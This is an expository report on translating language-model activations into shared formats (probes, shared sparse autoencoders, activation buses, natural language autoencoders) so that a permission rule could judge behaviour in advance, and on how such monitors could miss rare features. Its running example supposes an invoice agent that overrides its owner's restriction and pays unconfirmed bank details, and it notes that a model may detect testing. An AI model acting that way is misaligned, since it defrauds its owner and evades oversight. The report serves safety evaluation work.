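# Common representations of model internals for evaluating hypothetical AI behaviour

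## What would it mean to judge an AI system's behaviour before it happens?

Developers and regulators mostly judge an AI system by giving it tasks and counting its failures. Another approach is to look inside the system. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and most software agents, turns text into long lists of numbers and computes with them. Researchers can record those numbers and work out, in part, what they stand for. Several lines of recent research point towards a more ambitious use of these recordings, in which researchers would translate the internals of many different models into one shared format and then apply a single rule to it that sorts behaviour into permitted and forbidden. This is attractive because the rule might also apply to unobserved behaviour, meaning what a model would do in situations where nobody has yet seen it act.

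A company uses an agent, a language model with access to software tools, to pay its invoices. The agent reads incoming mail, looks up each supplier in the accounts system and sends the money. The owner has told it never to change a payee's bank details without the owner's confirmation. One morning an invoice arrives with a note saying that the supplier has moved banks and giving a new account number. The agent could follow the restriction by asking the owner first, or break it by updating the record and paying, which would send the money to a fraudster if the note was fake. The owner would like to know, before such a note arrives, which of these the agent will do.

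### Why testing runs short

The obvious way to find out is to send the agent many fake invoices. Suppose the owner sends 10,000, each with a plausible request to change bank details, and the agent asks for confirmation every time. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If the agent fails with probability p on each independent try, the chance of seeing no failure in n tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) presented the rule to fellow surgeons, some of whom had begun to claim series of operations with no deaths or complications. They explained that zero events in n patients gives an upper 95% confidence limit of 3/n, as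 long as n is above 30.

For the invoice agent, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. Expected failures are the failure rate times the number of uses, so the test result is consistent with up to 3,000 expected failures over ten million uses. The true number may be zero, but the owner cannot tell from the test. An agent that fails once in 100,000 requests would pass all 10,000 tests about nine times out of ten, and then fail around 100 times in ten million uses. Lowering the limit to one expected failure in ten million uses would take thirty million tests without a failure.

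*Five nines* is engineers' shorthand for 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports that on some question templates two models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, produced no failures in 100,000 evaluations, so there were no failures from which to estimate a rate. By the rule of three, 100,000 evaluations without a failure only rule out failure rates above 3 in 100,000, which is three times the target rate.

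Clean results from a test of ordinary size still provide a lot of evidence about common failures, but hardly any about rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should shift belief between two hypotheses, a given failure rate and half that rate. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, 138 clean prompts halve the odds on the worse hypothesis. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, 520 clean prompts only multiply those odds by 0.77. For failures rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean tests do not halve the odds.

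This arithmetic assumes that the tests resemble real use. The formula treats the fake invoices as independent draws from the same population as the genuine ones. Kaur lists two conditions separate from sample size: the tests must resemble real use, and good results must carry over to cases outside the test set. A bigger sample of the same kind won't fix a failure of either. A competent fraudster will write a note that the owner didn't think to test, and a model may notice that it is being tested.

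Published results often do not fit the rule of three. The audit in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares an OpenAI figure from repeated runs of one task, an Anthropic figure that counts tasks with thirty attempts at each, and a Gemini figure that counts one success in 5 to 30 attempts as a success. These counts cannot be treated as independent trials in the formula. The results also depend on the definition of failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) projects incidents at scale under three nested definitions, the strictest of which counts only harmful answers and the broadest of which also counts gibberish. The owner of the invoice agent must likewise decide whether the agent has failed if it drafts the new bank details but never saves them.

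### What there is to read inside a model

A passed test shows only that the model produced no bad output during the test. The computation that led to its answer is additional evidence.

Training sets a model's weights, usually billions of numbers, which then stay fixed while the model runs. The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a series of layers, a few dozen in most models that researchers study. An activation is the list of numbers the model computes at one layer for one position in its input. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) gives the typical length of that list as 3,000 to 8,000 entries for models with seven or eight billion weights. Each layer reads from and adds to a running vector called the residual stream, so a recording taken halfway through the layers includes what the earlier layers have computed.

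A feature is a property of the input or of the model's state that the network encodes, often as a direction in its activation space. "This message asks for a change of bank details" could be a feature, though researchers would have to test whether a particular model has it. They usually do this with a probe, a small classifier trained to read one property from activations. In this example, they would run the model on messages that ask for a change and messages that do not, record the activations, and fit a boundary between the two sets. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of features. Researchers don't have to list the properties in advance, but a person or another model then has to work out what each entry means.

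The difference between weights and activations matters a great deal for prediction. Anyone who has the file can examine a model's weights as soon as training ends, without running the model, but activations exist only while the model runs on a particular input.

### From an activation to a verdict

Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, use a notation that suits the proposal. Write hₘ(x) for the activation of model m on input x. An encoder Eₘ, fitted to that model alone, carries the activation into a shared format Z, where activations from other models can go as well. A decoder carries it back, and the pair makes up the model's adapter. Kim and colleagues then train a tool Q once over Z and apply it to any connected model. Put a permission rule R where they have Q, and the whole proposal fits on one line:

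x → hₘ(x) → z = Eₘ(hₘ(x)) → R(z) = permitted, forbidden or undecided

Their Z is a space of 3,072 numbers. It could also be a list of labelled features, a description in English or a diagram of the computation, and the choice matters a lot. R is a precise statement that sorts behaviour into the three verdicts, and writing one is itself a hard problem. For the invoice agent, suppose Z has an entry for "about to edit a payee's bank details" and another for "the owner has confirmed this edit". R returns *forbidden* when the edit is present and the confirmation is absent, *permitted* when both are present or there is no edit, and *undecided* when the translation is too poor to decide between them.

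Each step can fail independently. The agent may not have settled on the edit when hₘ(x) is recorded, so hₘ(x) would not contain it. The encoder may drop a detail that R needs, which is why R can return *undecided* instead of having to give a verdict without that detail. The confirmation entry records, at best, what the model treats as true, so an email forged in the owner's name could produce the same z as a real one.

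### Three kinds of unobserved behaviour

Behaviour that nobody has seen yet can arise in very different situations. The mildest is a new input that an evaluator could write down and run today. For example, a request for new bank details might come as a scanned letter when all earlier requests came as plain emails. The evaluator disconnects the payment system, runs the agent on the letter, records hₘ(x) and applies Eₘ and R. This requires access to the model's internals and an encoder that stays accurate on text unlike the text used to fit it. It also requires a mock accounts system that responds realistically, because an agent's later inputs depend on its earlier actions.

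Anyone who can run the model on the letter can also observe what it does, so reading its internals is useful only if it adds information that the simulated run doesn't give. It might, because language models choose their words partly at random. One careful run does not rule out a careless one later, and the activations could conceivably show a leaning towards the forbidden edit even in runs where the model never makes it. Only experiments can settle whether activations help predict the edit in this way.

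Behaviour is harder to judge on inputs too rare to turn up in sampling. For example, the agent might break the restriction only when the note quotes a real past invoice, switches language halfway and arrives on the last working day of the year. Without that input x, the evaluator cannot compute hₘ(x) or anything that depends on it. The evaluator can search for such inputs or try to estimate the risk without finding them.

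In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the risk of unwanted behaviour in deployment, where models answer billions of queries a day, from test sets of hundreds to thousands. For each test query, they measured the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour, which is often small but above zero even for queries that look safe in a single run. They then fitted a line to the ten riskiest queries on a suitable scale and extended it to much larger numbers of queries. When they forecast the risk at 90,000 queries from 900, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. This method uses far more information from each test than the rule of three, which uses only pass or fail. However, it assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and it estimates the size of the risk without identifying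 the input that would trigger it.

To cover inputs that nobody will ever write down, the chain would have to start instead with an encoder that takes in the model's weights, and use a rule about everything the model could compute with them. In principle, the weights fix the model's response to every input, or the odds of each response if the model picks words at random, but this doesn't give us a way to find those responses without running the model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of research that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, defines understanding a network partly as being able to predict its behaviour from its mechanisms, "even on arbitrary inputs". The review lists prediction in unseen situations among the field's goals and concludes that the field has a considerable distance to go on most of them.

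Sometimes the model to be judged has not been trained yet, or its developer is about to change it. If the vendor behind the invoice agent announces an update for next month, the owner does not yet have the new weights or activations to read. A forecast would have to rely on earlier versions, and on evidence that readings from one version help predict the behaviour of the next. Barez, in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, proposes monitoring models during training for abilities that have not fully emerged, which would at least shorten the time without readings. Once the update exists, the owner needs only a new adapter to read it in the shared format. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, about 10,000 matched text positions were enough to fit an adapter with everything else in the shared format frozen. However, they had first screened the main models for compatibility,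 and the candidates split sharply into those that aligned well and those that hardly aligned at all.

### What sharing the format would add

Researchers can already build probes and feature dictionaries for one model at a time, but one reason to share them across models is to save labour. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) write in *SharedSAE* that each new model currently requires another SAE, another set of feature descriptions and another round of analysis. If the owner of the invoice agent switched vendors, somebody would have to find the bank-details feature again and rewrite the rule around it. With a shared dictionary, a single list of sparse features that several models use, the feature's label would still apply after the switch. Ognev and colleagues trained one on four models of about a billion weights each, and could attach further models without changing the labels. The shared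 dictionary kept 96.6% of the explained variance that separate SAEs achieved, where explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that a translation recovers.

A single rule for all models would be more useful, and the nearest existing evidence for one comes from probes. Kim and colleagues trained probes for nine properties, including refusal, toxicity and sentiment, on pooled activations from four models. The average AUROC was 0.966, against 0.963 for probes fitted to each model separately. (AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) The pooled probes reached 0.959 on a fifth model that was not used to train them. So one decision boundary can work for several models, at least when the models are compatible. But the task was fairly easy. For toxicity, the positive examples were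 online comments and the negative ones were news items, so a probe could do well by telling comments from news. Also, none of the nine properties is a judgement about whether an action is allowed.

Sharing Z and R would also make verdicts comparable. Suppose a probe built for one vendor's model gives 0.9 for "about to edit bank details" and a different probe built for a competitor's model gives 0.6. The two numbers are on different scales, so the owner learns little about which agent is safer. With one Z and one R, different verdicts on the same note would point to a difference between the agents, provided that both encoders are equally faithful. If one encoder loses more information than the other, a dangerous model can be judged safe.

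No published system appears to combine all the parts. Kim and colleagues and Ognev and colleagues have encoders and a shared format but no permission rule. Barez sketches a pipeline that starts with a question about a model, goes through its internals, and ends with an explanation and a correction. The pipeline includes a shared representation layer that gathers signals from different levels of a model. He calls the whole proposal "a proposed research agenda, not a finished system".

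GAVEL, by Rozenfeld and colleagues, comes closest. It defines 23 labelled elements, such as "Payment Tools" and "Send/Transfer", trains a detector to find them in a model's activations, and applies Boolean rules to the results. It reuses the same rules and training texts on four models. This can be read as a small version of the full chain, with the detector as Eₘ, the list of 23 elements as Z and the Boolean formula as R. However, each model needs its own detector, trained on its own activations, and a rule either fires or does not, with no verdict for doubtful cases. The rules fire while the model is generating text, when the behaviour is already under way. The elements also do not fit the invoice agent. "Send/Transfer" marks a model that is telling a user to send something, so it helps to catch a chatbot running a scam but would miss an agent that edits the payee record itself.

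## Can one set of internal concepts serve several models?

A sparse autoencoder learns its own list of features, often tens of thousands of them, and one of these might fit the invoice agent better than GAVEL's hand-written elements do. But the list can serve as the shared format Z only if each feature stands for the same thing in every model.

### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation

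Most of the work on shared dictionaries starts from the TopK SAE. For an activation x, it computes

a = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + b_lat)

x̂ = W_dec TopK_k(a) + b

The encoder subtracts a learned offset b from the activation x, multiplies the result by the matrix W_enc, and adds a second offset, b_lat. This gives one score for each dictionary entry. ReLU turns negative scores into zero, and TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the others to zero. An entry *fires* if its score is still nonzero after this step. Each entry also has a direction in activation space, which is a column of W_dec. The decoder multiplies each nonzero score by its entry's direction, adds up the results, and adds b back to get x̂, an approximation of x.

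Ognev and colleagues trained dictionaries with 32,768 entries on activations x of 1,152 or 2,048 numbers, with k set to 128. The dictionary is much larger than the activation because models seem to represent more features in an activation than it has dimensions. Training adjusts the matrices until x̂ is close to x, but it does not reward entries for being meaningful. Researchers hope that sparsity makes them meaningful, since a small number of entries has to account for each activation.

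Explained variance measures how close x̂ gets:

explained variance = 1 − Σᵢ‖xᵢ − x̂ᵢ‖² / Σᵢ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²

Here i runs over the positions in a test text, and x̄ is the average activation. The top of the fraction is the reconstruction's total squared error, and the bottom is the total squared error from always guessing the average. If the SAE's error is a fifth of the error from guessing, explained variance is 0.8. It is negative if the reconstruction is worse than guessing the average. Both sums pool all positions, which matters a lot for rare features.

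### From matching dictionaries to training one

The simplest way to share a dictionary is to train an SAE for each model and match entries that activate on the same text. Ognev and colleagues matched each entry in one model's SAE to the best-correlated entry in another's, allowing several entries to share a match. The median correlation was still only about 0.45, partly because even two SAEs trained on the same model learn different entries.

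The crosscoder, a design from 2024, is one dictionary trained on two models together. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) describes a crosscoder in which each model has its own encoder and decoder. The crosscoder averages the scores from the two encoders, applies one sparsity step to the average, and passes the result to both decoders. Each dictionary entry therefore has one score but two directions, one in each model's activation space. The averaging makes the crosscoder awkward for judging a single agent, because the evaluator would have to run the other model on every input too.

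*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presented a method for image models that avoids this problem. At each training step, one randomly chosen model's encoder produces the scores, and each model's decoder learns to reconstruct that model's activation from them. The dictionary then works with any one model without the others. However, the method does not require two models to use the same entries for the same image.

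Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025), in *SPARC*, added that requirement by summing the scores from all models and making every model use the k entries with the highest totals. They also trained each model's decoder to work from the other models' scores. They tested the method on three inputs: images in DINO, images in CLIP, and captions in CLIP. When entries were selected separately for each input, 48.8% of them fired for only two of the three. With joint selection, every entry fired for all three inputs or for none. On a large set of photographs, the concepts that an entry stood for in different models had an agreement score of 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.22 for the earlier method.

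Some of that agreement may come from the joint choice itself, because models that have to use the same entries will appear to agree. Ognev and colleagues tested this by training the SPARC design on language models and measuring how well each entry's scores in two models correlated. The median correlation was 0.937 with the joint choice and zero when entries were chosen separately for each model. The models still agreed on about 7,600 frequently used entries, but not on the much larger number of rarely used ones.

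### SharedSAE, step by step

Ognev and colleagues designed SharedSAE so that a model could use the shared dictionary by itself. They trained it on Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, which come from four developers and use four different tokenizers.

The first obstacle is that the models split text into different tokens, while training needs activations that they computed from the same text. One model may have a single token for "1989" where another has "198" and "9". The alignment program goes through all four token sequences together. If the next tokens don't spell the same text, it keeps adding tokens to the shortest stretch until all four match. It then records each model's activation at the last token of its stretch. Of about four million stretches, 93% were a single token in every model and needed no extending.

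When a stretch gets longer than 16 tokens, the program skips the rest of the passage. This happened in only nine of about 11,500 passages. Seven contained Khmer, Hebrew or Lao script, and the other two contained 17-digit reference numbers, which two of the tokenizers split into single digits. Such numbers are rare in the training text, which came from educational web pages. But a German bank account number in international format has 20 digits in a row when written without spaces, so a dictionary trained on invoices could lose much of the text that matters most to the invoice agent's owner.

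Each model m then has its own encoder, which scores the same 32,768 entries:

a_m = ReLU(W_enc^m(x_m − b_m) + b_lat^m)

To choose which entries fire, SharedSAE divides each model's scores by their overall length ‖a_m‖, adds them up, and takes the top k:

I = TopK_k(Σ_m a_m / ‖a_m‖)

Ognev and colleagues call this a vote. The division is necessary because typical activation sizes in the four models differ by a factor of around a thousand. Suppose there are two models and three entries, only one of which can fire. The first model's scores are (0, 3, 4) and the second's are (4000, 3000, 0). Adding them directly gives (4000, 3003, 4), so the first entry fires, although the first model does not use it. Dividing each model's scores by their Euclidean length (5 and 5,000) before adding gives (0.8, 1.2, 0.8), so the second entry fires, which is the only one both models use. In a trial run without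 the division, Gemma accounted for 93% of the total vote and two of the other models for almost none.

The vote determines only which entries fire. Each decoder still receives its own model's original scores for those entries, so SharedSAE preserves how strongly each entry fired.

In half of the training steps, chosen at random, one model's scores determine which entries are used for all four models. The owner of the invoice agent would run only one model, so its encoder has to learn to select entries well without the others. In an early version, this raised Gemma's reconstruction score from 0.155 to 0.727 when only Gemma's scores were used to select entries.

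The last ingredient is cross-reconstruction. SharedSAE takes Qwen's scores, scales them to the size of Llama's, passes them through Llama's decoder, and compares the result with Llama's real activation. It does this for every ordered pair of models. The training loss is

L = average error on each model's own activations + average error across pairs + a small term that revives unused entries

Removing the cross-reconstruction term only slightly reduced how well each model's scores reconstructed its own activations, but the variance those scores explained in another model's activations fell from 0.602 to 0.042. So models can share a choice of entries without having interchangeable scores.

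### How much the shared dictionary keeps

With entries selected separately for each model, SharedSAE reached an average explained variance of 0.803, against 0.831 for dedicated SAEs trained on one model each. On the same data, the method from *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* reached 0.760, the SPARC design 0.613, and a crosscoder 0.574. Ognev and colleagues had to adapt two of these methods from image models, which may have lowered their scores. When SharedSAE used one model's scores to reconstruct another's activations, it reached 0.749, but this figure relies on the true size of the target model's scores, which would not be available in practice. Using a learned substitute for that size lowers the result by a few points.

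Another test replaced the real activation with its reconstruction and let the model continue. On a scale where 1 means the model predicts text as well as before and 0 means it does no better than with the average activation, SharedSAE scored 0.957 and the dedicated SAEs 0.963, so sharing made predictions on ordinary text only slightly worse.

Good reconstruction is not enough for a permission rule, because the rule has to refer to particular entries. When the four models each chose 128 entries for the same piece of text, on average all four had 59 of them in common. Those common entries alone gave an explained variance of 0.725. But more than half of each model's entries were missing from at least one other model's list. An entry that ranked 120th in one model and 140th in another would fire only in the first model. A rule that checks whether one entry fires could therefore give two models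 different verdicts even though they had computed nearly the same thing. A rule that uses the encoder's scores before the TopK step would probably be less fragile.

### What the shared entries mean and do

To write a rule, somebody has to know what each entry stands for. Ognev and colleagues sampled 100 entries, had a language model label each one from the texts where it fired most strongly, and used an automatic test to score how clear each label was in each model. Only 10.6% of the label-model pairs passed their threshold of 0.9. Labels that passed in at least one model carried over fairly well, with an average clarity of 0.850 across all four.

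Sharing does not seem to cause the shortage of clear labels, since between 4.1% and 10.2% of labels passed for the dedicated SAEs. But the shortage seriously limits rule-writing, whoever trains the dictionary. Many of the labels describe grammar or spelling, such as "possessive form" or "word-initial uppercase fragment". In a separate check, a labeller described 90 entries once for each model, and the four descriptions matched for 88 of them. This is encouraging, but Ognev and colleagues had chosen most of the entries partly because they correlated well across models. The owner of the invoice agent can't choose the concept this way, because the rule needs an entry for bank details whether or not that entry is clear.

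Even a label that fits all four models may not tell us what the entry does in each. Ognev and colleagues gave every labelled entry an input score, for how well it tracks the text going in, and an output score, for how much it affects the text coming out. Between models, the correlation was 0.52 for input scores and 0.48 for output scores. An entry's output score in one model therefore accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in its output scores in another.

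They also tried adding an entry's direction to a model's activations while it was writing. When added strongly enough, the direction for rock layers made all four models write about geology. Entries for month names and citation years had no such effect in any model. An entry can detect something in the text without helping to produce it. For the invoice agent, an entry that fires on "new bank details" might only mean that the note mentions them. The owner needs to know whether the agent is about to act on the note, and the same entry could be more or less closely connected to that action in a different model.

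### Attaching a model that arrives later

After training SharedSAE, Ognev and colleagues freeze its dictionary and attach new models to it. The original models determine which entries are used for each piece of text, and the new model's encoder and decoder learn to work with those entries. But half of the time, as in the original training, the new model alone determines the entries.

In one test, a dictionary was trained on three of the four models and the fourth was then attached, with each model left out in turn. On average, the attached model reached 97.9% of the explained variance of its own dedicated SAE. Qwen3.5-2B was also attached. It is a hybrid model in which three of every four layers use linear attention, which takes less computation than the usual attention mechanism. None of the original models has such layers, but the hybrid still reached 97.2%. Practice at choosing alone was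 essential here, raising explained variance from 0.349 to 0.779. Attaching a model took about an hour at most on a single graphics processor.

The invoice agent would run on a model trained to follow instructions, while the dictionary came from base models, which have only learned to continue text. The tests included one instruction-trained model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and the shared dictionary matched that model's dedicated SAE. This is a good sign, but the model's base version was among the original four, and all of these models are far smaller than those companies use as agents. Ognev and colleagues did not test whether larger models can share a dictionary.

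In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) propose a way to attach a model that takes less work. They start from an SAE that already has labels, here one for Gemma 2 2B, and call it a Concept Atlas. They run the same texts through Gemma and the new model and record the highest value each feature reaches on each text. Then they fit a linear map between the two sets of numbers. The best of the five maps they tried is a rotation, possibly with a reflection, that brings the two sets as close together as possible without stretching either. To find chess features in the new model, a researcher selects the Atlas entry for chess and uses the map to see which of the model's own features match it most closely. In three versions of Llama 3.1 8B, the top features for that query fired on chess commentary.

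This needs no new SAE or labels, but the translation is rougher. Ognev and colleagues tried a similar linear map with their own frozen dictionary. It reached only 69% of the explained variance of a dedicated SAE for Gemma and 67% for Qwen3.5, against more than 97% for a trained encoder and decoder. The comparison is a little unfair, since Puri and colleagues want to find and steer concepts, not to reconstruct activations. Puri and colleagues also record only the highest value in each text, so their map learns which concepts occur together in a text but not where they occur. This matters for the invoice agent, whose rule requires the owner's confirmation to come before the edit.

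### Concepts that only one model has

A shared dictionary is best suited to features that models have in common. An evaluator may be more interested in bad behaviour that only one vendor's model shows. Joint training tends to neglect the features behind such behaviour, because an entry that helps to reconstruct two models' activations reduces the training error more than an entry that helps with only one.

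Jiralerspong and Bricken tested crosscoders on artificial data, where they knew which concepts each model had. They made up 2,048 concepts, gave each of two simulated models 51 that the other lacked, and trained several kinds of crosscoder. Every kind learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones. They then built a crosscoder that reserves some entries for each model and fixes those entries' directions in the other model at zero. It found more of the exclusive concepts but wrongly marked more entries as exclusive. They argue that safety auditors should accept this trade-off, because missing a feature is worse than checking one too many.

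With real models, the reserved entries revealed differences that affect behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B and found Qwen entries for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and a Llama entry for American exceptionalism. Turning the main Qwen entry up or down changed how much the model censored its answers. The ordinary crosscoder found only one broad version of the Qwen feature. In a second pair of models, they found an entry specific to GPT-OSS-20B that controls whether the model refuses to reproduce copyrighted text. That is close to the kind of feature a permission rule would need.

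SharedSAE reserves no entries for individual models. Ognev and colleagues looked for entries that responded in only one model and confirmed 24, or 0.07% of the dictionary, 21 of them in Gemma. The four models may have nearly everything in common, but SharedSAE's training also rewards entries for working across models, so features that only one model has may never have got an entry.

Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, let training decide which entries to share. Their method, GB-SAE, uses one encoder for all models, after a fixed random projection that gives every activation the same number of dimensions. Each entry j has a gate gⱼ between 0 and 1. If z is the list of scores, the shared part is z × g and the private part is z × (1 − g), multiplied entry by entry. GB-SAE then reconstructs the activation as

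shared scores × shared dictionary + private scores × that model's private dictionary

A term in the training loss pushes every gate towards 0 or 1. A shared GB-SAE entry has one direction that all the models use, whereas a SharedSAE entry has a different direction in each model.

For three image models, the shared dictionary alone explained 0.54 of the variance, and the shared and private dictionaries together explained 0.60. A separate SAE for each model explained 0.71, so the unified dictionary loses more explained variance here than in SharedSAE. Zhu and Luo then froze the shared dictionary and attached CLIP. The shared part explained about half of CLIP's variance, and adding a new private dictionary raised this to 0.83. A rule written only over the shared entries would therefore miss about a third of the variance in CLIP's activations, even though GB-SAE can recover it. Zhu and Luo tested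 only image models. They report that the split between shared and private depends on how strongly training pushes the gates, and there is no principled way to choose this setting.

### A shared space without a dictionary

Kim and colleagues share a dense space instead of a list of entries. In a dense space, all 3,072 numbers are usually active and no single number has to mean anything. They call it the Universal Activation Bus. For a model m with activation h, the encoder and decoder are

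E_m(h) = Φ_in(A_enc^m N_m(h))

D_m(z) = N_m⁻¹(A_dec^m Φ_out(z))

N_m puts the model's activations on a standard scale and reduces the correlations between their dimensions. A_enc and A_dec are linear maps fitted for each model. Φ_in and Φ_out are small neural networks that all models share.

Training combines three losses. The self-reconstruction loss measures the error after each model's activation is mapped into the shared space and back. The cross-reconstruction loss measures the error when one model's point in the space is decoded into another model's activation. Neither loss forces two models' points for the same text to be close together, so training also uses a contrastive loss. Within a batch of 4,096 texts, this loss is lower when one model's point for a text is closer to another model's point for the same text than to that model's points for the other texts.

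To add a new model, Kim and colleagues freeze everything else. For each text, they average the points from the four original models, then train the new model's adapter to place its point near that average and to reconstruct the new model's activations. The original models' coordinates stay fixed, so existing probes and rules apply to them unchanged.

They added OLMo-2-7B, one of the models that had passed their compatibility screen, in this way. Given OLMo's point for one of 3,600 texts, they could identify another model's point for the same text more than 99% of the time. OLMo was the fifth model on which the pooled probes reached an average AUROC of 0.959, but an owner who relied on that average would not know that one probe had become much less reliable. The probe for bias, which separates ambiguous from unambiguous questions in a test about social stereotypes, scored between 0.956 and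 0.988 on the original models but only 0.853 on OLMo.

A dictionary can also be trained on a dense space. Kim and colleagues trained one TopK SAE on the shared points from the four original models, with 32 entries active at a time. On the same text, two models typically had about 24 of their 32 entries in common, and this was also true of OLMo, which was not used to train the SAE. They report that the shared SAE kept 94% to 99% of the usefulness of SAEs trained on single models, but this figure depends on the baseline. They set 0% as the performance of a model with its activation set to zero, which ruins its predictions. Measured directly, the shared SAE added two to six times as much prediction error as a dedicated one. They also routed activations through the Bus to a verbalizer built for another model.

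Another experiment tested how much a point in the shared space determines what a model does next. Kim and colleagues took an activation from halfway through one model, translated it, and inserted it at the same depth in a second model, whose remaining layers then predicted the next token. These predictions matched the second model's own 72% to 88% of the time, but matched the first model's only about as often as the two unmodified models agreed with each other. When they inserted Llama's translated activation into Qwen and asked the combined system which AI model it was, it answered Qwen.

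The experiment gave the second model an advantage, because Kim and colleagues replaced its activation only at the last position and left its reading of the earlier text in place. It is still a warning for anyone writing permission rules, because activations halfway through the layers seem to contain a good deal of information about the text and much less about what a particular model will do with it. Two invoice agents could have almost the same z after reading the note about new bank details, and one could ask the owner while the other pays.

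### Why high explained variance can hide a lost feature

Suppose a feature is present at a fraction q of positions, with strength s, and V is the average squared distance of activations from their mean. If the translation loses this feature and nothing else changes, the squared error rises by s² at each of those positions. Explained variance therefore falls by

q × s² / V

Suppose the invoice agent's feature "about to edit a payee's bank details" is present at one position in 100,000 and s² is a tenth of V. Losing the feature completely would lower explained variance by 0.000001. When Ognev and colleagues retrained SharedSAE, its explained variance varied by up to 0.003, or 3,000 times that amount. The gap between SharedSAE and the dedicated SAEs is 0.028, so it could include the loss of 28,000 such features.

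Rare features are also hard to learn in training, because an entry for one hardly lowers the loss. SharedSAE trained on 3.9 million positions, so a feature that occurs once in 100,000 would have come up about 39 times. Even if an entry exists, it fires only when it is among the 128 strongest, and important features are not always strong. The training text was educational web pages, which contain hardly any examples of an agent using a payment system, so the entry that the owner needs may never have formed.

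Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that their averages give little weight to rare tokens, and some of their results suggest that this matters. They compared each entry's scores across models and found 925 entries with almost no correlation. These were mostly rare, firing a median of 76 times in 300,000 positions, compared with 1,359 for the well-correlated entries. The comparison also left out entries that fired fewer than ten times, or less than about once in 30,000 positions, so it would not have included a feature as rare as the one in the invoice example.

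There is some evidence that rare concepts can carry over between models. For rare content words, agreement between the models on which entries to use was only about a tenth lower than usual. Some rare entries also carried over perfectly. Entry 8,319 in one version of SharedSAE fired 50 times in 100,000 positions, and its 15 strongest positions were the same in all four models, each time on the word "free". But Ognev and colleagues selected such entries for their agreement across models, so these examples show that a rare entry can carry over, not how many do. The published examples are also single words or punctuation marks, which are much simpler than an intention to change a record.

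Low explained variance doesn't prove that concepts were lost either. OLMo's explained variance in the Bus was only 0.734, but most of the probes worked on it. For Qwen3-14B, the largest model that Kim and colleagues attached, it was 0.591, yet most of the positive examples for each of their nine properties were still closest to the right group. The variance that the adapter lost evidently wasn't needed to recognise those nine properties, but it might be needed to recognise others.

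A better test would look for the feature itself. The owner could collect cases where the agent is about to change bank details and similar cases where it is not, then train one probe on the original activations and another on the translated ones. The owner could then compare how many dangerous cases each probe misses. As a second check, the owner could replace the agent's activations with their reconstructions in the same cases. If an agent that used to ask for confirmation now pays at once, the translation has lost something that affected its behaviour. Both tests need examples of the agent about to break the restriction, and someone would have to stage these examples for behaviour that nobody has seen yet.

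## Can natural language be the common format?

A dictionary can only represent concepts that have entries, and it may have no entry for an unconfirmed change of bank details. English can express that idea without a prepared entry. The sentence "the agent is about to change the supplier's account number without asking the owner" could describe any vendor's agent, and the owner could read it without special training. If a program could translate activations into sentences like this, English could serve as the shared format Z.

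### How a natural language autoencoder works

In May 2026, researchers at the AI company Anthropic published a program of this kind, called a natural language autoencoder (NLA), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). It consists of two adapted copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, is trained to describe the original model's activations in words. The other, the reconstructor, estimates the original activation from that description alone.

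The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector. A language model normally converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before its first layer. At one position in the prompt, the program replaces the embedding with the activation multiplied by a constant. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one the activation came from, reads these passages. A learned linear map then turns the reconstructor's activation at the last token into a guess at the original activation.

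Write h for an activation scaled to length 1, z for a description, V for the verbalizer and G for the reconstructor. Training minimises

L = E_h E_{z∼V(·|h)} ‖h − G(z)‖²

This is the squared distance between activation and guess, averaged over many activations and over the descriptions that V might write for each.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because the reconstruction error cannot pass back through its choice of words. Training makes descriptions more likely when they lead to a small error.

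L does not require z to be true, or even to be English. In some early runs, the text turned to gibberish while explained variance rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text before each activation. This alone gives an explained variance of 0.3 to 0.4. A penalty then keeps the verbalizer close to the style of those summaries. The finished NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts or translating them into French lowered explained variance only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely on the descriptions' ordinary meaning rather than a hidden code.

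### Does the text describe something the model uses?

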